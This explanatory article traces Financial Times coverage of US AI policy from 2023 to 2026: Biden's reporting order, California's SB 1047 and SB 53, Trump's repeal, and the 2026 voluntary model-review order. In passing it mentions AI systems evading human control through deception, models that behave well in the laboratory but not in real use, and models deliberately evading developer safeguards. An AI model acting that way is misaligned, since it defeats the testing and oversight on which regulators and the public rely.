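# Financial Times coverage of US AI policy, 2023 to 2026

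## The Biden executive order and the FT's first reports, 2023 to 2024

The Financial Times (FT) is an international business newspaper based in London. Since October 2023 it has reported and commented on US artificial intelligence (AI) policy, which has changed direction more than once. President Joe Biden imposed reporting requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, and President Donald Trump withdrew them. California passed its own law, and the federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI at all.

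The FT covers such events in news reports, columns, guest articles and editorials. The paper is responsible for the facts in its news reports. A column gives the opinion of one of its regular writers, and a guest article gives the view of an outsider, often someone with a stake in the matter. Only the unsigned editorials state the newspaper's own opinion. The investment firm Lux Capital mentioned one guest article from the autumn of 2023, in which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman called for an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The proposal is their opinion, not the FT's. Most FT articles are behind a paywall, so many people who refer to them know only the headline, which is a poor guide to what a columnist argues.

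### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. No statute gives the president a general power to issue one, but *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report for Congress's nonpartisan research service, explains that lawyers widely accept that the power exists. An order has the force of law only where it rests on a power that the president holds under Article II of the Constitution or that Congress has delegated to the president. Courts can review whether the president had that power, and they can set aside an agency's action under an order if the action conflicts with a statute.

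An executive order also cannot authorize more spending than Congress has appropriated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), and a later president can usually revoke it. The briefing cites a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months before Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

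Biden used an executive order, despite its impermanence, because Congress had not legislated. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributed the reliance on executive power to lawmakers' inability to agree. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden called the order bold action but said twice that Congress still needed to act.

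### The reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order is more than a hundred pages long and covers civil rights, privacy, workers, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI, mostly by giving federal agencies tasks and deadlines. The duty that concerned AI developers most directly is in section 4.2 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023).

The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". Under the order, such a model is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts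 to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards to block the dangerous uses.

Such abilities are hard to establish before a model exists, so the order added a test that a company could apply in advance. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

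Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The interim threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in machines at a single site with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster at that threshold would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations if it ran at its theoretical maximum. Real training runs fall short of the maximum and take longer.

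A covered developer had to give the government information under three headings, "on an ongoing basis":

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights (the file of trained parameters, which is in effect the model itself), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, with a description of what the company had done to make the model safer.

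The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, which had 270 days to write it. Until then, section 4.2 required developers to hand over the results of any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication, but did not require them to conduct any.

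The reports went to the Commerce Department, which had the power to demand them under the Defense Production Act. Covington (2023), a law firm, described the Act as a Korean War-era statute and the main basis for the testing and reporting requirements. In its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce quoted the relevant passage, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. An earlier order had delegated that power to Commerce, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls.

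### What was in force by January 2024

Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the duty. It met the deadline on 26 January, when the bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop covered models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that agencies had used the Defense Production Act "to compel" developers to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results", and that owners of large clusters also had to report.

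The Commerce Department had proposed but not finalised a rule requiring US cloud companies to tell the government when foreign customers trained the most powerful models. The rule relied on emergency economic powers instead of the Defense Production Act. Nine agencies had delivered assessments of the risks of AI in critical infrastructure.

The order had asked for continuous reporting, but a survey collects information only once. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not propose a permanent system until 9 September 2024, in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would have to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed before it could stop. Commerce promised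 to keep the submissions confidential. The proposal was open for comment until 11 October 2024, and the order it depended on was revoked just over three months later.

### The FT's headlines and the order's text

The FT reported the launch under the headline "Biden moves to compel tech groups to share AI safety test results". "Compel" is a strong verb, but it is accurate for the developers that the order covered, because reporting was mandatory and the demand rested on a statute. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) used the same word on the day of the signing, and the White House used it three months later. "Moves to" is also accurate, since the duty did not yet bind anyone on 30 October. The short headline omits the threshold, which exempted most technology companies.

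The order required companies only to disclose information. It did not require a licence to develop or release a model, and it created no general power to block a release. Section 4.2 set no safety standard for models and no waiting period after a report, so a company could have sent Commerce alarming test results and released the model the next day without breaching the section.

Some contemporary accounts made the duty sound more like a condition of release. According to a Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE (2023), developers would have to share their results before releasing a system to the public. Section 4.2 does not tie developers' reports to a release date, although the government would often receive information before a launch because the duty extends to planned training. Biden went much further than Reuters, saying at the signing that the order would make companies "prove" that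 their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used". The White House adviser Ben Buchanan spoke in similar terms in January, in an Associated Press report carried by Carrier Management (2024), saying that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release and that companies "need to meet that bar". Section 4.2 set no such bar. On this point the FT's headline, which mentions only sharing test results, is closer to the legal text than Biden's statement was.

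The FT also published "Biden joins the AI regulation party", an opinion column by Rana Foroohar that represents her view, not the paper's. Whether the order counted as regulation depends on the part. The order required model developers only to provide information. In section 4.3, however, Biden told agencies to take steps towards making safety guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure. Mandatory guidelines would be regulation in the ordinary sense.

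The launch came two days before the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the timing itself drew press coverage. Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the first day of the summit. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Harris gave the speech away from the conference to get more press attention, and that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a US safety institute the same day, days after Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had promised that Britain would set up the world's first. On 3 November the FT ran an item headlined "America is a friend, it's not trying to 'upstage' the UK". In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Gill cited the item as part of the debate over whether the American announcement had overshadowed the British one.

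### The first objections

Criticism began on the day of the signing. According to The Washington Times (2023), technology companies and free-market advocates, including the trade group NetChoice, said the order could smother innovation and hold the US back in a global race. In *The world grapples with how to regulate artificial intelligence*, Ingram quoted James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, who called the order "regulation run amok". Ingram also noted that the order did not require companies to get a federal licence for AI research or reveal how they trained their models.

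Much of the complaint centred on the computing threshold. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* summarised the argument that 10^26 operations was an arbitrary limit on the next generation of models, and that similar limits on earlier technologies would have left the world poorer. The number is arbitrary in the sense that nothing is known to change at exactly that point, and Commerce had authority to revise it. But a developer that crossed the threshold only had to file reports and could continue training, so it did not limit development.

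Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive and board partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected to the method more than the number. In *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, published in Hardcore Software, he argued that the order assumed an urgent need to regulate and bypassed the democratic process to do it.

The administration argued that safety rules and innovation were compatible. In London, Harris called for legislation that "strengthens AI safety without stifling innovation", as quoted in the Jersey Evening Post's *Vice president Harris sets out measures*. The order includes support for research, small developers and the immigration of AI specialists, and by January 2024 the National Science Foundation had opened a pilot programme offering researchers computing power and data from 11 federal agencies and more than 25 outside partners. This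 is a reasonable reply to the charge of hostility to the industry, but it does not settle what the reporting would have cost or whether disclosure would have led to controls later. The innovation argument was strongest on those questions. "Smothering" is hard to defend as a description of the duty that Commerce actually imposed.

The legal objection was more serious. At a U.S. House hearing, one member complained that Congress had "wisely" not authorised the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, and that Biden had used emergency defence powers to do so anyway. A January 2025 brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that earlier presidents had used the Defense Production Act for shortages of physical goods and production crises, and that the Act's definition of "national defense" was too narrow to support parts of the order.

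Commerce had answered this in its September 2024 proposal. It said that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already relied on AI, so the government had to know which advanced models American companies were building, how reliable they were, and whether an adversary could steal or disable them. On that reading, the reports were a study of the defence industry's suppliers, which the Act expressly allows. The argument works reasonably well for requiring companies to supply information, but it would have been much harder to make for the requirement Biden described at the signing, that companies prove their systems safe before anyone could use them.

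## California's vetoed safety bill and the law that followed, 2024 to 2025

The Biden order only required AI developers to report on their most powerful models. A California bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed too great a risk. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. In June the FT reported on the industry's campaign against it under a headline about a "kill switch". In September, while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, the FT published an explainer, which The Irish Times ran under licence as *Will California pass an AI law that is dividing Silicon Valley?* (2024). In it, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, which in effect meant every company able to build a top model.

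### How SB 1047 would have worked

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model only if its training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as in the Biden order. It also placed a developer's duties on anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune such a model (train it further on new data).

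Those duties centred on "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

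Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing the tests and safeguards. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

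The vetoed bill would have required developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from stopping or punishing employees who took concerns about compliance or dangerous models to the authorities. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model.

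The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could be up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. The attorney general could also claim damages.

The FT explainer in The Irish Times covers most of this accurately, but it is imprecise about liability. It says the penalties applied to developers "whose tools cause death, theft or harm to property". Under the bill, the attorney general also had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties. The explainer also gives $10 million as the possible fine for cloud companies that failed to keep customer records, but that was the maximum for a series of related violations. The maximum for a first violation was $50,000.

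### The amendments and the vote

The bill had changed considerably by then. In the spring, the policy analyst Dean Ball attacked an early version that he said would have made developers guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no "hazardous capability" (*Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, 2024). He objected that such a guarantee is very hard to give for a general-purpose tool. The final text instead called for developers to take "reasonable care" and file a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer.

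LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the last two sets of amendments to 19 and 22 August. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that some of the changes came from the AI developer Anthropic and other critics of the original bill. The amendments narrowed the scope for civil penalties, but the final bill still allowed the attorney general to sue companies. The libertarian magazine Reason overstated the change when it credited lawmakers with removing provisions that exposed companies to such suits.

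The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by a final vote of 48 to 16, according to a Wikipedia article mirrored on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) also records 48 votes in favour. Fortune (2024) reported a vote of 41 to 9 that day. This was probably an early count, since 41 is the smallest possible majority in the 80-seat Assembly and members can add their votes after the result is announced. The state Senate approved the amended bill the next day by 30 to 9.

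### Was it a "kill switch"?

The bill's term was "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of the model and any derivatives that the developer controlled. A company that ran its model on its own or rented servers could comply by being able to turn the model off there, without building anything into the model itself. The FT explainer, however, described the kill switch as something developers would build into their larger new models.

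Fortune also used the label, on the day of the vote, and so did *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a legal article in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*. The label conveys that the ability to shut a model down was mandatory, but it also suggests that somebody other than the developer might control the switch. The bill mostly left the decision to the developer, who had to set out the conditions for a shutdown in advance. Cloud companies were a partial exception, because they had to be able to stop a customer from training or operating a covered model. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction but had no direct power to turn a model off.

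The label mattered most in the dispute over open models, whose developers publish the weights for others to download and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI professor, said the requirement would discourage open-source developers, according to heise online's *Veto against Californian AI law*. Start-ups and academics were afraid to build on a model that its maker might switch off at any moment. The final text largely resolved this concern, because the shutdown duty did not cover downloaded copies running on other people's machines, which the original developer cannot control.

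Open developers had better reason to worry about the rule against releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk than about the shutdown clause. In their safety protocols, they would have had to assess what might happen after others modified a model, including by removing its safeguards. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot restore the safeguards or withdraw the copies. Even without the shutdown clause, the bill might therefore have allowed a company to offer a powerful model through its own website but not to publish the weights.

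### The arguments for and against

Opponents said the bill made developers responsible for what other people did with their models. IBM's research director, Dario Gil, told the FT that predicting how people will use software is "a very difficult problem". In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2024) in July, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned of a chilling effect on AI investment and small businesses. This argument is weaker for most start-ups, because they would never have trained a model covered by the bill's $100 million threshold. But the threshold would not have protected start-ups that depended on large companies continuing to publish their models.

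Meta complained in a letter, quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". This objection was harder to answer, because annual audits were to begin in January 2026 but the state had until January 2027 to issue the rules for auditors and its first guidance on preventing unreasonable risk. For up to a year, companies and auditors would have had to judge "reasonable care" largely from industry practice and any existing federal guidance.

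Fortune (2024) reported in September that OpenAI argued Congress should set the rules, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Wiener told the FT that he would happily "pack up and go home" if Congress passed a strong law, but said Congress had struggled to regulate technology.

Wiener mainly argued that the bill required only what the largest developers had already promised to do. More than a hundred employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling such testing "feasible and appropriate", and supporters cited the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House and at the 2024 Seoul summit. They also noted that "reasonable care" was already a familiar legal standard, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) recounts. If the companies meant what they had promised, the bill's main added burden was that they could be held to it in court. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*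 (2024) described liability as the industry's real objection. That may be true of some companies, but it does not explain the opposition of critics such as Li, or of Democratic members of Congress such as Nancy Pelosi, whom the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) listed among the opponents.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The FT's report, published under licence in The Irish Times as *California governor vetoes bill to regulate artificial intelligence* (2024), opened with the governor's concern for innovation and the "intense pressure" from technology companies. Both were real, but Newsom's main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that the bill selected models by size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.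 It would also impose strict rules on a large model performing basic functions, because it took no account of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

The FT report quotes those objections accurately but leaves out how much Newsom conceded. The governor agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. The report also lists Anthropic as a supporter of the bill, although an FT explainer had more carefully called its support "qualified".

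In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill in his veto message for going both too far and not far enough. The two criticisms are compatible, since a law based on how people use AI could cover a small, dangerous system and exempt a large one doing routine work. But such a law would be a poor fit for SB 1047's purpose, which was to address what a model could do in the wrong hands, a danger that exists regardless of where its ordinary customers use it. Wiener also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis, and said that the governor's office could have raised its objections while there was still time to change the text. An override needed two-thirds of both houses, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had won 48.

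The FT also published an editorial on the veto, which two replies quote. Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re* (2024) quoted the FT's view that safety rules would be better "hashed out and enacted at a federal level" and objected to its call to "rework the proposed rules", which the advocacy group wanted lawmakers to pass quickly. Omaar (2024), in *California Legislators Not Equipped to Rework AI Law*, agreed with the FT that getting regulation right was worth the effort but argued that redrafting would not help, because legislators did not yet know enough about how AI causes harm. The quotations show that the FT preferred federal rules and wanted California's improved, but not whether it thought Newsom was right to veto the bill.

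### The expert report and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that Li and other researchers would help the state develop guardrails based on an empirical study of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). The group's final report, in June 2025, called for "targeted interventions" that weighed AI's benefits against its material harms, even though Li had opposed the bill and choosing her could have looked like a way to set the issue aside.

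Lex, the FT's financial commentary column, discussed the report that month in *It is time AI started to play by the rules*. It highlighted the finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and the growing evidence that some models follow instructions in the laboratory but not in real use. Lex concluded that safety laws, despite their flaws, were "better than doing nothing", and that guardrails would protect investors too. It cited a similar bill in New York as part of its case. Lex was less reliable on SB 1047. The legislature passed the bill, whose disclosure rules were milder than its other requirements, but Lex wrote that California had "almost passed" a law making developers "come clean" about possible harms.

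Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. After the report came out, his office revised the bill to follow its recommendations more closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls the new law a "pared-back successor", with most provisions taking effect on 1 January 2026.

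| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train; large-scale fine-tuners; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models that take over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| What they publish | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model |
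| Release of a risky model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No equivalent ban |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Dropped |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | No compulsory audit; developers describe any outside evaluation |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Largest penalties | 10 to 30 per cent of training compute cost, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
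| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

Like SB 1047, SB 53 selects models by computing power, and it takes no more account of how customers use them. Newsom's central objection to the 2024 bill therefore also applies to the law he signed in 2025. The burden on companies has changed, however, and they now mainly have to explain what they are doing about catastrophic risks. Newsom said the new law "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry grow.

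The disclosures are still fairly demanding. A large developer must publish a framework covering its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its planned safeguards and its internal governance, and review it every year. Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. A developer can choose modest safeguards, but as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* notes, it may not lie about how it manages catastrophic risks or whether it is following its own framework.

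The duty to report incidents became considerably narrower. SB 1047 covered any listed event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including the theft of model weights. SB 53 mostly requires a report only after harm has occurred. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materialises, and a loss of control that leads to injury or major damage. As an exception, a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards can be reportable before anyone is hurt. A developer that discovered the theft of its weights before anyone had misused them would probably have had three days to tell the attorney general under SB 1047, but would generally not have to report the theft under SB 53.

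## Trump's repeal, the AI Action Plan and the return of federal model reviews, 2025 to 2026

President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the Biden order within hours, ending its reporting duty. On 23 January he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which began a review of what agencies had already done under Biden's order. News accounts sometimes merge the two steps.

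### What ended and what survived

Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted the main safety and transparency requirements for developers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, added that work on proposed rules had stopped too. Those rules included the Commerce Department's plan for quarterly reports, so the revocation stopped the permanent reporting system before it had started.

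Most of the agencies' other work was already complete. According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), agencies had carried out more than a hundred tasks by the order's first anniversary. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told IAPP that the completed items would probably stay in place after the repeal unless agencies replaced them. Trump had not yet rescinded a more recent Biden order on building data centres.

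Order 14179 targeted this remaining work. Its stated policy, in the text reproduced by CounselStack, was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". O'Brien and Parvini (2025) explained in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* that officials had to review every action that stemmed from the Biden order and suspend any that conflicted with the new policy. They also had to rewrite the rules on the government's use of AI, which required agencies to show that their tools were not harming the public or stop using them. An AI action plan was due within 180 days. The order did not name any policy that was holding back AI development.

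Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* later said that order 14179, which replaced Biden's order, "effectively ended safety testing requirements", but the revocation of Biden's order had done that three days earlier. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) got the sequence right but repeated the older mistake of saying that developers had to share their test results before releasing a model.

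### The arguments over the repeal

The administration argued that Biden's "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" would stifle private innovation and threaten American leadership in AI. Trump also wanted AI systems to be free from "engineered social agendas", which O'Brien and Parvini linked to Elon Musk's warnings about "woke AI".

The complaint about burdens does not fit the reporting duty well, since developers only had to disclose information. It is a more plausible objection to the conditions on government use, which could have kept an agency from using a tool. But the revocation also removed some help for AI. Frazier (2025) noted in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* that it reversed Biden's instruction to the federal government to adopt the technology.

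Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under Biden, called the replacement order "backward looking" because agencies would spend their time reviewing programmes that already helped people. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, another former official there, predicted that companies would feel free to pause safety measures and resist working with safety institutes abroad. He told IAPP that the industry had long said it could adopt good practices voluntarily, and that the country was now "in the middle of a live experiment" to find out whether it could. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution saw less of a break, since much of Biden's order resembled Trump's first-term AI orders.

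### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its plan on 23 July 2025. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Unpacking Trump’s AI Action Plan*, described it as a 28-page roadmap for cutting regulation and speeding up the use of AI, and Trump issued three related executive orders. The plan has three pillars:

- **Innovation.** Agencies would remove rules that held AI back, support open models and worker retraining, and change what the government demands of the AI systems it buys. A clause on federal funding for states also belongs here.
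- **Infrastructure.** The government would encourage the building of data centres and semiconductor factories and strengthen cybersecurity.
- **International diplomacy and security.** The United States would promote its technology abroad, control exports of advanced chips, and assess the national security risks of AI models.

The administration had repealed Biden's reporting duty but kept much of the government's interest in testing. The summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists model evaluations, national security assessments, biosecurity and research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) among the plan's priorities. The AI policy newsletter Transformer headlined its assessment *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. But the plan did not require developers to report anything, so the government's knowledge of unreleased models depended on developers'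 cooperation.

Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) cited an FT report that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced AI chips had reached China in the three months after Trump tightened export controls. If so, any stricter controls under the plan would achieve little without better enforcement, which Chatham House argued would need help from allies. It also noted that the plan did not call for global collaboration on AI safety.

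The plan's official title was *Winning the AI Race*. The FT's *Could America win the AI race but lose the war?* questioned that idea in December 2025. The summary under its headline called the notion of an end-of-times battle with China "part delusion, part lobbying tool for Silicon Valley".

### Mythos and the order that Trump postponed

The administration changed its approach in spring 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Platformer reported that the White House considered the model a national security risk and opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. According to the accounting firm EY, the government announced on 5 May that several developers had agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to new models before release.

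Officials then drafted an executive order to create a formal but voluntary review process. The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing on 21 May but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China (quoted in Axios, *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

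Axios reported that Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the White House adviser David Sacks had all spoken to Trump in the preceding day. Semafor's sources said the three had persuaded the White House to drop the signing. OpenAI, however, supported the order.

### FT opinion in the spring of 2026

In its editorials, the FT argued that Washington was doing too little. QOSHE, a site that lists newspaper opinion pieces, gives the standfirst of an FT editorial of 17 April on Mythos: "America is putting too much trust in the AI industry's ability to police itself." On 27 May, six days after Trump postponed the order, the FT called an order on testing frontier models "a significant first step" in the standfirst of another editorial. This is consistent with the paper's preference for federal rules in its 2024 editorial on SB 1047.

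The columnists wrote more about the public. In "Why Americans dread AI", published on 12 May, Edward Luce called fear of AI "as close to a national consensus as it gets". He recalled that AI company leaders used to warn that the technology could wipe out humanity, and complained that they now dismissed anyone with doubts as a "doomer". He argued that there was "nothing inevitable" about the speed and shape of AI unless democracies gave up their say in it.

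A newsletter writer objected the same day that this was no consensus, citing a February YouGov poll in which 45 per cent of Americans saw AI as more negative than positive. The critic also suspected that opposition to data centres had more to do with the environment and electricity bills than with AI, and said that Luce had ignored the danger of letting an undemocratic country take the lead. The poll weakens the claim of a consensus, although people can fear a technology and still expect it to do more good than harm. The point about China is harder to dismiss, because voters may be able to slow AI at home but not in China, and anyone arguing for democratic control has to explain why it would be worth the risk of falling behind. The critic agreed with Luce about the chip industry, which supports light regulation in the name of beating China while hoping to sell China more chips.

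Other columnists described the same hostility. *AI has an awful image problem* (2026), an FT column reprinted under licence in The Irish Times, proposed moving taxation from income to capital if AI concentrates wealth. Tax Research UK's *Should we live in fear of AI?* (2026) quotes Camilla Cavendish's warning that voters "may take things into their own hands" if nobody slows AI down.

The Financial Times' *How to close AI's accountability loophole*, a guest article of 28 May that the FT's Chinese site also carried, starts from the postponed order. AI Directory identifies the author as Karen Kornbluh, who ran the national AI office under Biden. Kornbluh argued that AI companies were gaining an advantage by avoiding rules written for humans, much as Uber had by insisting that it was not a taxi company. For example, a chatbot can give medical advice without a doctor's licence or liability for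 malpractice. Kornbluh wanted elected officials to set standards, and pointed to nuclear power, where operators must report incidents and are liable for accidents even when they are not at fault.

Kornbluh's phrase "accountability-free zone" is too strong, because the article itself discusses a lawsuit in which a court must decide whether product liability law covers a chatbot. The critics of the repeal have better evidence on competition. In February, Anthropic had weakened its promise to have safety measures in place before release, arguing that without common rules the least careful companies would set the pace. This is at least one early result from Venkatasubramanian's "live experiment". The article opened by saying that the White House had "scrapped" the order, but Trump signed a revised version five days later.

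### The June order compared with Biden's

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 without a ceremony. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some in the industry had wanted 14 days, and the signed text allows 30.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, let the government examine it, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get it early.

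| | Biden order, October 2023 | June order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 on mainly biological data | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities |
| What developers share | Information about training, security and ownership of the weights, and red-team results | Access to the model itself |
| When | On an ongoing basis | For up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
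| Compulsory? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | No |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The June order goes further than Biden's in one respect, because it lets the government examine models and run its own tests, whereas Biden's officials had to rely on what developers told them. It also selects models by what they can do, which avoids Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. But participation is voluntary, and the order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

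Press accounts often simplified the timing. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) described 30 days of access before publication. The order's text places the period before release to other trusted partners, who may have the model for some time before the public does. It also sets 30 days as the maximum, so a developer could offer a week.

The White House insisted that this was not regulation, saying in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) described this as the most important clause, because Washington had spent weeks discussing an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Transformer's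 *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* described the order as a defeat for opponents of regulation, since an administration that had begun by mocking "AI safety" was now inviting companies to submit their models for testing. Both readings are reasonable, because the government had accepted that it needed early access to powerful models without accepting that it should have the power to require it.

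Critics doubted how much the order would achieve. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) welcomed it as a step forward but said voluntary frameworks "are not enough". In Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026), critics called the reassurance "performative" and warned that cuts under DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting drive, had depleted the government's security teams.

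The voluntary framework was due by 1 August (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). CBS News reported in September that officials had finalised it in August but had not yet published it. Because the framework was unpublished and the threshold was classified, outsiders could not check which models the government had examined or what it had found.

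### The export controls on Anthropic

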